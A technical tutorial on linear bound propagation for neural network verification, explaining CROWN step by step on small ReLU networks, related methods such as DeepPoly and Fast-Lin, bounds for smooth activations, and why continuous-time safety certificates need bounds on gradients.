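# Linear bound propagation for neural networks: from CROWN to certified bounds on gradients

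## What a certified bound is, and why some safety proofs need the gradient

Neural network verification proves statements about a trained network for every input in a region, whereas testing checks only examples. Linear bound propagation, one of its main methods, computes two linear functions of the input, one below the network's output on the whole region and one above it. When the region is a box, a short formula gives the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one, and the output is guaranteed to lie between these two values. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, a version that works for many kinds of network. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it.

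Much of the early work was on whether a small change to a picture could change the label an image classifier gives it. Control engineers now use the same tools to prove that a robot or an aircraft stays within safe limits. When such a system moves continuously in time, the proof depends on the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each input, so bounds on the output alone are not enough.

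### Networks and the verification question

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Layer k takes a vector zₖ₋₁ from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ and applies an activation function σ to each entry:

yₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  zₖ = σ(yₖ),  with z₀ = x, the input.

Each entry of zₖ is the value of one neuron, and the matching entry of yₖ is its pre-activation. The last layer usually has no activation function, so the network's output N(x) is the last y. The most common activation is the ReLU, σ(y) = max(0, y), which consists of two straight pieces. Others, such as tanh and the sigmoid, are smooth S-shaped curves.

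*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The rows of W₁ are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1, −1). For the input (3, 5), the pre-activations are −2, 5 and −5, the ReLUs turn them into 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network computes the larger of its two inputs, because max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ and the last two neurons together pass x₂ through unchanged. Bollig also gives a second network of the same shape with less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but we can't tell from three values how large the error gets on other inputs.

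*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) frames verification as asking whether a network N satisfies s(N(x)) > 0 for every input x in a region C, where s is a score computed from the network's output. For an image classifier, C might contain every image whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most ε, and s is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. When s is linear, it can be merged into the last layer, and the question becomes whether the resulting network's smallest output over C is positive.

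In a well-known example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, for a collision-avoidance system on unmanned aircraft. One property requires that the network's score for "clear of conflict" never exceed 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The property covers all of the infinitely many situations that meet these conditions.

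### Why testing points cannot settle it

A single bad input refutes a property, so searching for one is a sensible first step. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which starts from random points in the region, repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the score, and projects it back whenever it leaves the region. A failed search does not prove that the property holds, however, because it may have missed a bad input.

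In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of this with a handwritten eight. They ran a search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, and the image was still classified as an eight under the worst perturbation of size 0.1 that the search found. An exhaustive search found another perturbation of the same size that caused the image to be classified as a two.

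Zhou and colleagues produced such cases on purpose. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points but behave well around them. They then kept only the points that were missed by both an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, in regions that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. The experiment shows that an extensive, well-designed search can miss errors known to exist. It does not measure how often testing misleads in practice, because networks trained in the ordinary way need not contain errors this narrowly confined.

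### Why exact answers are expensive

For ReLU networks, an exact answer is always possible in principle. If we fix which of its two linear pieces each ReLU uses, the whole network becomes linear, and a linear programme can settle that case in polynomial time. But a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such cases.

Katz and colleagues argued that no method can avoid this growth in general, unless P = NP. They translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which holds when at least one of three true-or-false terms is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

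1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if any of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. A ReLU network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. With n clauses, the sum can reach n exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. Whoever can decide whether the network ever outputs n can therefore solve 3-SAT.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired two gaps in the original proof. The first concerns the inputs, which are real numbers that the proof has to force towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives the value 0 and passes. The second gap is in the argument that the problem is no harder than NP, which relied on guessing a bad input without showing that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer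 and Lange instead guess the active piece of every ReLU and solve the remaining linear programme. The result therefore stands, and finding an input that meets given linear conditions on input and output is NP-complete. The problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

Strictly, this is the complexity of finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which belongs to the class coNP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard for a single hidden layer and a single output, on any input region that contains an open set, so restricting the region to a small box does not remove the worst-case hardness. Many practical instances are easier, but Zhang and colleagues noted in 2018 that Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz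 and colleagues, could take several hours to find the smallest input change that alters the decision of a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons.

### Sound, complete and merely inconclusive

A certified bound gives up exactness for speed. Suppose the true minimum of N over the region is m. A bounding method computes a number L that is guaranteed not to exceed m. If L is positive, so is m, and the property holds for every input in the region. If L is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive. For example, if m = 0.3 and L = −0.1, the property is true but the bound is too loose to prove it.

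A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. A single bound computation is sound but incomplete. Repeating it on smaller and smaller pieces of the region can make the method complete, but the amount of computation may again grow exponentially.

Software that implements a sound method can still certify false properties. When Zhou and colleagues ran existing verifiers on their hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN in one configuration certified all nine false properties of one network. The cause, since fixed by the developers, was a shared library that silently assumed a particular setting in average-pooling layers. An older version of the verifier Marabou also certified false properties, for reasons that remained unclear. The field's annual competition has adopted the idea of testing verifiers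 this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample, so a verifier that certifies any of them likely has a bug.

### Interval bound propagation and its weakness

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues write the interval before a linear layer as a centre μ and a radius r, and obtain the interval after it from

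μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh, maps the two endpoints of an interval to the endpoints of the new one. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it treats each interval as independent, even when several depend on the same input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) illustrates this with a network that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], the first term has the interval [0, 1] and the second [−1, 0], so their sum has the interval [−1, 1]. The endpoint 1 would require x to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

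The same thing happens in Bollig's maximum network when both inputs range over [0, 1]. The three pre-activations lie in [−1, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 0], and the ReLUs turn these into [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0]. The resulting output interval is [0, 2], but the true range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, so x₁ would be 2, which is outside the region. Interval propagation therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5, even though the output never exceeds 1.

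Such errors tend to accumulate over many layers. One remedy is to train the network so that its intervals stay tight. Gowal and colleagues trained networks this way on handwritten digits and cut the share of test images without a robustness certificate from 19.32% to 8.05%, for perturbations of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This remedy does not help someone who has to verify an existing network without retraining it.

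Linear bound propagation keeps the bounds as linear functions of the input, so that x and −x cancel before it takes a minimum or maximum. It introduces no error on compositions of linear functions (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026, *Verified SHAP*). Error enters only where an activation function is nonlinear. CROWN builds these bounds by working backward from the output to the input.

### Discrete time: values are enough

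In control problems, the network often represents a certificate, a function of the system's state whose behaviour proves safety or stability. The bounds needed for the proof depend on how the state changes over time.

A discrete-time system jumps from one state to the next by a rule xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ). To show that it stays safe, one can look for a function h that is negative at every unsafe state and satisfies

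h(g(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

A system that starts with h ≥ 0 then keeps it at every later step. Stability is proved similarly, using a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and shrinks with every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some κ > 0, on a set that the system does not leave. Both conditions compare a function's values at two successive states. If V and g are networks, V(g(x)) is a deeper network, and proving the condition is an ordinary problem of bounding its output.

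### Continuous time: gradient times dynamics

A continuous-time system follows a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), where f gives the velocity at each state. There is no next state at which to evaluate h. What one can ask is whether h is rising or falling at this moment, and the chain rule gives the answer:

d/dt h(x(t)) = ∇h(x) · f(x).

The gradient ∇h measures how much h changes per unit of movement in each coordinate, and f gives the speed in each coordinate. Their dot product is the Lie derivative of h along the motion.

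The simplest barrier condition, in the form Li and colleagues give for a system without free control inputs, is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −α h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. The set where h is non-negative must also lie inside the safe set. The function h may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does. Starting from a positive value h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), and so never reaches zero in finite time. The corresponding Lyapunov condition is

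V = 0 at the equilibrium, V > 0 elsewhere, and ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κ V(x),

again with κ > 0 and on a set that the motion does not leave. V then decays at least as fast as e^(−κt), and the state approaches the equilibrium.

A one-dimensional system illustrates both conditions. Let dx/dt = −x, with the states from −1 to 1 as the safe set. For h(x) = 1 − x², the Lie derivative is (−2x)(−x) = 2x², which is never negative, so the barrier condition holds. For V(x) = x², the Lie derivative is −2x² = −2V, so the Lyapunov condition holds with κ = 2. If the dynamics are dx/dt = x instead, the Lie derivative of h at x = 1 is −2. The barrier condition requires at least 0 there, so it fails, and the state leaves the safe set from there.

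Bounds on the values of h do not bound its gradient. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to h changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. The slopes of the linear functions that enclose a network do not bound its gradient either. On the interval from −1 to 1, the ReLU lies between the constant 0 and the line (y + 1)/2. These two bounds have slopes 0 and 1/2, but the ReLU has slope 1 for every positive y.

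The continuous-time condition also requires the certificate to have a gradient. Li and colleagues point out that V must be differentiable for the continuous-time theorem but not for their discrete-time one, and a ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks. Earlier work had used linear bounds on network outputs to verify barrier functions for discrete-time systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) addresses continuous-time systems, which required linear bounds on the gradient and on its product with the dynamics.

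## How CROWN bounds a small ReLU network, step by step

CROWN replaces every activation function with two straight lines, one above it and one below. It then works backward until only a linear function of the input is left. A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show every step.

Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. The two pre-activations are

s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂,

and the output is N(x) = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d). Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, begin their running example with the same two neurons.

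The true range of the output is [0, 2]. If s and d are both positive, the output is s + d = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the output equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the output is 0. Interval propagation gives a range of [−2, 2] for both s and d, so the range is [0, 2] for each ReLU and [0, 4] for the output.

### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose a pre-activation y is known to lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns y itself, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Both cases are already linear. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation:

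a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l), for any a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and we can choose its slope a.

Both inequalities can be checked by splitting on the sign of y. For negative y, the ReLU is 0, a·y is at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because y ≥ l. For y ≥ 0, the ReLU is y, and a·y ≤ y because a ≤ 1. The upper inequality then becomes y(u − l) ≤ u(y − l), which simplifies to y ≤ u.

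In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is y/2 + 1. This line meets the ReLU at y = −2 and y = 2 and is furthest above it at y = 0, where the gap is 1.

Using a single lower line makes the relaxation looser. The smallest convex region around the ReLU on [l, u] is a triangle, whose lower boundary has two edges, the lines 0 and y. Singh and colleagues keep only one of them to limit the number of lower bounds. If a later neuron adds up p unstable ReLUs with positive weights, and each has two possible lower lines, these can be combined into 2ᵖ lower bounds. With one line per neuron there is a single lower bound, however deep the network is.

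### From the output back to the input

To find an upper bound on N, start from the exact expression ReLU(s) + ReLU(d). Both coefficients are positive, so each ReLU can be replaced by its upper line:

N(x) ≤ (s/2 + 1) + (d/2 + 1).

Now put in the definitions of s and d. The terms in x₂ cancel, which leaves

N(x) ≤ x₁ + 2.

On the box, the right-hand side is at most 3, which improves on the interval bound of 4 because it accounts for s and d depending on x₂ in opposite ways. The bound is still not exact. At x = (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1, so both ReLUs return 1, but each upper line equals 1.5.

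For a lower bound, replace each ReLU by its lower line. With slope 0 this gives N(x) ≥ 0, which is exact.

When a neuron has a negative coefficient, CROWN uses its lower line in the upper bound on the output and its upper line in the lower bound. For example, the output could be the difference ReLU(s) − ReLU(d) instead of the sum. To bound it from above, we use the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second, because replacing ReLU(d) with something smaller makes the difference larger. With lower slope 0, the upper bound is s/2 + 1 = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The difference reaches 2 at x = (1, 1).

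### The general statement

Zhang and colleagues state this procedure for any number of layers in Theorem 3.2. Over each neuron's pre-activation range, the line α_U(y + β_U) bounds the activation from above and the line α_L(y + β_L) bounds it from below. For an unstable ReLU, α_U = u/(u − l), β_U = −l, α_L = a and β_L = 0. Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative slopes for simplicity, but the theorem extends to negative ones.

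Fix one output j of an m-layer network. Let Λₖ be the row vector of coefficients that the bound gives to the pre-activations of layer k. The recursion is

Λₘ = eⱼ,

Λₖ₋₁ = (Λₖ Wₖ) ⊙ λₖ₋₁ for k = m, m − 1, …, 1.

Here eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The product Λₖ Wₖ gives the coefficients of the activations in layer k − 1. Where a coefficient is non-negative, the matching entry of λₖ₋₁ is that neuron's upper slope α_U, and where it is negative, the lower slope α_L. A vector Δₖ₋₁ collects β_U or β_L by the same rule. At the two ends there is no activation to relax, so λ₀ consists of ones and Δₘ of zeros. The theorem then says that, for every x in the region,

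Nⱼ(x) ≤ Λ₀ x + Σₖ Λₖ (bₖ + Δₖ), with the sum running from k = 1 to m.

The lower bound has the same form, but it uses the lower line where a coefficient is non-negative and the upper line where it is negative. Zhang and colleagues write Ω for the lower bound's coefficients.

In the example, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W₂ is (1, 1), and the biases are zero. The recursion starts with Λ₂ = 1. Both entries of Λ₂W₂ = (1, 1) are positive, so the recursion uses the upper slopes, which are both 1/2, and Λ₁ = (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying Λ₁ by W₁ gives Λ₀ = (1, 0). Since Δ₁ = (2, 2), the constant is 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 2 = 2, and the bound is again x₁ + 2.

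The proof repeats two steps, starting at the last layer. The first step replaces each activation function with a line that bounds it from above if its coefficient is positive and from below if its coefficient is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The second step replaces yₖ with Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ, which is equal to it, so this does not loosen the bound. The bound then has the same form as before but refers to an earlier layer, so the steps can be repeated. Each pass gives an upper bound at least as large as the previous one, so the final function of x is at or above the network's output everywhere in the region.

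All of this depends on the ranges l and u being correct. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) computes them layer by layer, and CROWN does the same. The first layer's pre-activations are linear in the input, so their ranges are exact. These ranges fix the lines for the first layer's neurons. The procedure then treats each pre-activation of the second layer as if it were an output, bounds it by a backward pass, and uses the resulting ranges to fix the lines for that layer's neurons.

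### The extremes of a linear function

The last step is to turn the linear function into a number. On a box, where each xᵢ lies between ℓᵢ and uᵢ, the minimum of a·x + b is at a corner. A coordinate with a positive coefficient should be as small as possible, and one with a negative coefficient as large as possible. Li and colleagues write this as

min (a·x + b) = a⁺·ℓ + a⁻·u + b,

where a⁺ keeps the positive entries of a and sets the others to zero, and a⁻ does the same for the negative entries. For the maximum, ℓ and u trade places. The lower bound on ReLU(s) − ReLU(d), for example, is −x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1. Its minimum is at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where it equals −2.

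Robustness questions often use a ball around a given input x₀ instead. An ℓp ball of radius ε contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε. For p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any coordinate, and the ball is a box with equal sides. For p = 2 it is ordinary distance, and for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. Corollary 3.3 of Zhang and colleagues gives the upper bound for any such ball:

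Nⱼ(x) ≤ ε‖Λ₀‖_q + Λ₀ x₀ + Σₖ Λₖ (bₖ + Δₖ), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lower bound is −ε‖Ω₀‖_q plus the corresponding terms for Ω. To see why, let x = x₀ + εv, where v has norm at most 1. Only the term εΛ₀v depends on v, and the largest value of Λ₀v is by definition the dual norm of Λ₀, which is the ℓq norm when the input is bounded in the ℓp norm. This step finds the exact maximum of the linear function, so all the looseness comes from the lines that bound the ReLUs.

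Changing the input ball changes the pre-activation ranges as well as the last step, because both use the same formula. Suppose the example's inputs lie in the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The coefficients of s and d, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have ℓ₂ norm √2, so s and d now lie between −√2 and √2. The upper lines become (y + √2)/2, their sum is x₁ + √2, and the upper bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. On the ℓ₁ ball, the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, both ranges shrink to [−1, 1] and the upper bound is 2. The true maximum is 2 in both cases, at x = (1, 0), so the bound for the diamond is exact.

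### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line is the best one available, but any lower slope between 0 and 1 is sound. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Two triangles make up this area, one on each side of zero, and together they measure

a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·u²/2.

The expression is linear in a, so its minimum is at an endpoint of a's range. CROWN sets a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 when u < |l|, so the line follows the ReLU closely on the longer side of the range.

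Suppose y lies in [−1, 3] and a network computes ReLU(y) − y, which is never negative. The area between ReLU and its lower bounding line is 0.5 for slope 1 and 4.5 for slope 0. Slope 1 gives the lower bound y − y = 0, which is exact, while slope 0 gives −y, whose minimum is −3.

CROWN's slope rule works less well on the two-neuron network, where u = |l| = 2 and the area is 2 for every slope. With the same slope a for both neurons, the lower bound is a·s + a·d = 2a·x₁, whose minimum is −2a. Slope 0 gives the exact answer, 0, but CROWN's rule picks slope 1 at a tie and gives −2, which is worse than the lower bound of 0 from plain intervals. This happens because the area is measured for each neuron separately and doesn't reflect how the lines combine in later layers. A user can always compute both bounds and keep the better one, since both are sound. Later versions of CROWN optimise the slope.

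### Adding a second layer

The sum then feeds into another neuron, with pre-activation t = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d) − 1 and output ReLU(t). The true range of t is [−1, 1], so the true maximum of the output is 1.

Take lower slope 0 in the first layer. The bounds on the sum are 0 and 3, so t lies in [−1, 2], and the new neuron is unstable. Its upper line is

2/3 · (t + 1) = 2/3 · (ReLU(s) + ReLU(d)).

The backward pass continues through the first layer, where the sum is at most x₁ + 2. The output is therefore at most 2/3 · (x₁ + 2), which is at most 2. Interval bounds alone give t in [−1, 3] and the output in [0, 3].

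If we use the interval range [−1, 3] for t and keep everything else the same, the upper line is 3/4 · (t + 1) and the output bound is 3/4 · 3 = 2.25. So the backward pass lowers the bound from 3 to 2.25, and the tighter range for t lowers it from 2.25 to 2.

Slope 1 in the first layer lowers the bottom of the range of t, which becomes [−3, 2]. The upper line becomes 2/5 · (t + 3), and the output is at most 2/5 · (x₁ + 4). The maximum of this bound is still 2, but at x₁ = −1 it equals 1.2, compared with about 0.67 for slope 0. The difference would matter if further layers combined this output with other terms.

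The lower bound is worse with the tighter range. With the range [−1, 2], the area rule gives the second-layer neuron slope 1, so the output's lower bound is t's lower bound, −1. With the looser range [−3, 2], the rule gives slope 0 and the lower bound is 0, which is exact. Tighter ranges in an early layer usually help, but they can make the final bound worse when they change the slope the rule gives.

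### Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter, and DeepPoly

Several groups found nearly the same computation at about the same time, from different starting points.

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, came shortly before CROWN and shares two of its lead authors. It handles only ReLU networks and gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). The sign of a coefficient then affects only the constant, so the upper and lower bounds have the same coefficients and can share one matrix. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for computational efficiency. Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN, which allows the two slopes to differ. In the example, Fast-Lin bounds the network's output between x₁ and x₁ + 2, so its numerical bounds are −1 and 3.

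Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, wanted to train classifiers with guaranteed robustness. They began with the triangle around each ReLU. Minimising the output subject to these triangles is a linear programme. Its dual is a second problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound on that minimum, so a reasonable choice is enough and neither problem has to be solved.

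Choosing the dual variables here amounts to choosing the slopes of the lower bounds. The triangle's two lower edges correspond to the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y on the ReLU's output z. Adding the first with weight 1 − a to the second with weight a gives z ≥ a·y, so the weight a is the lower slope. Weng and colleagues point out that the dual variables Wong and Kolter use lead to the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin, although the two papers justify the choice quite differently.

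Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that tracks sets of possible values through a program. For each neuron, it stores linear lower and upper bounds in terms of earlier neurons, along with numeric lower and upper bounds. To get the numeric bounds, it substitutes the linear bounds into one another until only the inputs remain, which is the same computation as CROWN's backward pass. Like CROWN, it gives a ReLU's linear lower bound a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the linear bounds. The two rules differ only at a tie, where DeepPoly takes slope 0.

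| Method | Lower slope in the example | Linear lower bound | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter | 1/2 | x₁ | −1 |
| CROWN with the area rule | 1 | 2x₁ | −2 |

All of them give the upper bound 3. The order in the table reflects how each rule handles a tie and is weak evidence of how the methods compare on larger networks.

Singh and colleagues also designed DeepPoly to remain sound in floating-point arithmetic, where a computer rounds every result. They note that the implementations by Katz and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues are not sound under such rounding.

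*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts all of these methods into one framework. Each method quickly approximates the solution to a problem in which a convex region replaces the graph of every activation function. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the dual approach cannot beat the best relaxation of this kind. For the two-neuron network, the best relaxation uses the full triangles and gives [0, 3]. No choice of lower slope can bring the upper bound down to 2, because the gap comes from relaxing the two ReLUs separately.

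To test how much this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle relaxation exactly for a range of image classifiers. The certified perturbation sizes were only slightly larger than those from Wong and Kolter's quick method. The smallest harmful perturbations that an attack could find were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the sizes certified by the exact solution. Part of that gap may be due to the attack, but comparisons with exact solvers showed that the relaxation left many robust images without a certificate.

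### Backward and forward propagation

We can also propagate linear bounds forward, as we do with intervals. Each neuron then gets a pair of linear functions of the input, and the next layer combines these pairs according to the signs of its weights. The backward pass instead starts from the quantity we want to bound and chooses a line for each neuron only after computing that neuron's total coefficient.

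The rest of Singh and colleagues' running example shows why the delay helps. The second layer of their network computes the sum p = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d) and the difference r = ReLU(s) − ReLU(d). The two outputs are

o₁ = ReLU(p) + ReLU(r) + 1 and o₂ = ReLU(r).

The aim is to prove that o₁ is always larger than o₂. DeepPoly's bounds for the separate outputs are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap and so don't prove it. If we instead start the backward pass from the difference o₁ − o₂, the two copies of ReLU(r) cancel before we replace them with linear bounds. This leaves ReLU(p) + 1, which lies between 1 and 4, so the difference is always positive.

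Forward linear bounds do no better here than subtracting the intervals. With slope 0 for the unstable neurons, they give o₁ ≥ 1 and o₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4 + 3/2, so the lower bound on o₁ − o₂ is −1. The bound on o₁ uses a lower line for ReLU(r) and the bound on o₂ uses an upper line, as if the neuron could have two values at once. Weng et al. and Zhang et al. recommend bounding the difference between two class scores directly.

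Li and colleagues compare the backward pass to backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient. Both start with a 1 at the output and multiply by the weight matrices while moving back toward the input. At each activation function, backpropagation multiplies by the derivative at one particular input, whereas CROWN multiplies by the slope of a line that bounds the function over the neuron's whole range. One pass takes a similar amount of time in both methods, but CROWN also needs passes to compute the ranges of the intermediate neurons. DeepPoly lets the user save some of this work by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the numerical ranges there. In the two-neuron network, stopping at the ReLUs gives the interval bound of 4 again.

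## Smooth activations, running cost and the 2018 experiments

For each activation function, CROWN's backward pass needs only a line above it and a line below it, both valid on the neuron's range. Extending the method from the ReLU to tanh, arctan and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), therefore requires only computing such lines for these functions.

### Chords and tangents

All three curves are convex (they bend upward) for negative y and concave (they bend downward) for positive y. Between any two of its points, a convex curve lies below the chord that joins them and above its tangents. A concave curve lies above the chord and below its tangents.

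Zhang and colleagues choose the lines from the signs of l and u, the ends of the neuron's range. If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the range, so the chord between its end-points is the lower line and a tangent at any point d in the range is the upper one. If u ≤ 0, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

When l < 0 < u, the curve bends both ways, and a chord or an arbitrary tangent may cross it. The upper line then passes through the left end-point, (l, σ(l)), and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0, where the two slopes must agree:

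(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

The lower line passes through the right end-point and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0:

(σ(u) − σ(d)) / (u − d) = σ′(d).

CROWN solves these equations by binary search. If the solution lies beyond the other end of the range, the chord is a valid bound, and CROWN uses it instead of the tangent.

The upper line is sound on both sides of zero. For y ≥ 0 the curve is concave, so it never rises above its tangent. Between l and 0 the curve is convex, so the line minus the curve is concave and has its minimum at one of the two ends. This difference is zero at l and non-negative at 0, so the line never drops below the curve. A binary search only approximates d, but an implementation can stop on the side where d is slightly too small. The line is then slightly too steep, but it still passes through the left end-point, so it stays above the curve.

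### A tanh neuron between −1 and 2

Suppose a tanh neuron has a pre-activation between −1 and 2. The end-points of the curve are (−1, −0.762) and (2, 0.964). The search puts the upper line's tangent point at d ≈ 0.458 and the lower line's at d ≈ −0.770. After rounding outward, the result is

0.582y − 0.200 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.816y + 0.055.

The upper line is tight on the left but reaches 1.687 at y = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1. By the same argument as before, the tangent at any d from 0.458 to 2 is also a valid upper line. The tangent at d = 2 is exact at the right end, but at y = −1 it is about 0.75, far above the true value of −0.762. As with the lower slope of a ReLU, the best choice depends on the rest of the network. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) therefore defines tightness for the network as a whole, and *Automated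 Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) uses automated algorithm configuration to make the choice.

A more recent recipe avoids the binary search. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, fix a slope m first and then shift the line up just far enough. The required offset is the maximum of σ(y) − my over the range, which occurs either at an end-point or where σ′(y) = m. For tanh, the second condition gives y = ±artanh √(1 − m). With m = 0.5, these points are ±0.881, where tanh(y) − y/2 is ±0.266. The values at the end-points, −0.262 and −0.036, lie in between, so

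y/2 − 0.267 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ y/2 + 0.267.

Since every slope gives a valid line, a program can adjust the slope without checking soundness again. Kern and colleagues compared their lines with the hand-made ones in α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN that optimises slopes. They used two six-layer digit classifiers with 500 neurons per layer and 100 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. Before optimisation, their lines certified 29 images for the sigmoid network and 16 for the tanh network, while α-CROWN's certified 27 and 10. After optimisation, their lines certified 33 and 21, and α-CROWN's certified 33 and 20, so the better starting lines made little difference. Their lines also took longer to compute, at about 200 seconds per network instead of less than 20.

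### Any activation with two valid lines

CROWN's theorem covers any activation function for which we can compute a valid line above and below. Zhang and colleagues mention leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus as further examples. GELU, which many language models use, is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends the chord-and-tangent rules to it. For functions without a convenient formula for the points where σ′(y) = m, Kern and colleagues first enclose the curve between two piecewise linear functions, which requires only a bound on how steep the curve can be. We can also compute valid lines for the derivatives of smooth activations, which makes linear bounds on gradients possible.

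A ReLU whose range lies on one side of zero adds no error, whereas a tanh neuron adds some error on any range wider than a single point. But as the range narrows, the error of a smooth activation shrinks faster than that of a ReLU whose range is centred on zero. On a range of width w, the gap between a smooth curve and its chord is at most w²/8 times the curve's largest absolute second derivative, which is about 0.77 for tanh. For w = 0.1, the gap is at most about 0.001. The ReLU's upper line has a maximum gap of w/4, or 0.025 for the same width.

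### Quadratic bounds

Zhang and colleagues also tried parabolas, adding a term ηy² to each bounding line. For a ReLU on [−2, 2], for example, y²/4 + y/2 is a valid lower bound. The area between it and the ReLU is 2/3, compared with 2 for any of the straight lower lines.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, with s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, this parabola gives

N(x) ≥ (s² + d²)/4 + (s + d)/2 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + x₁.

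The minimum on the box is −0.5, at x = (−1, 0). This bound is tighter than those from the lines with slopes 1/2 and 1, but looser than the one from slope 0, which is exact.

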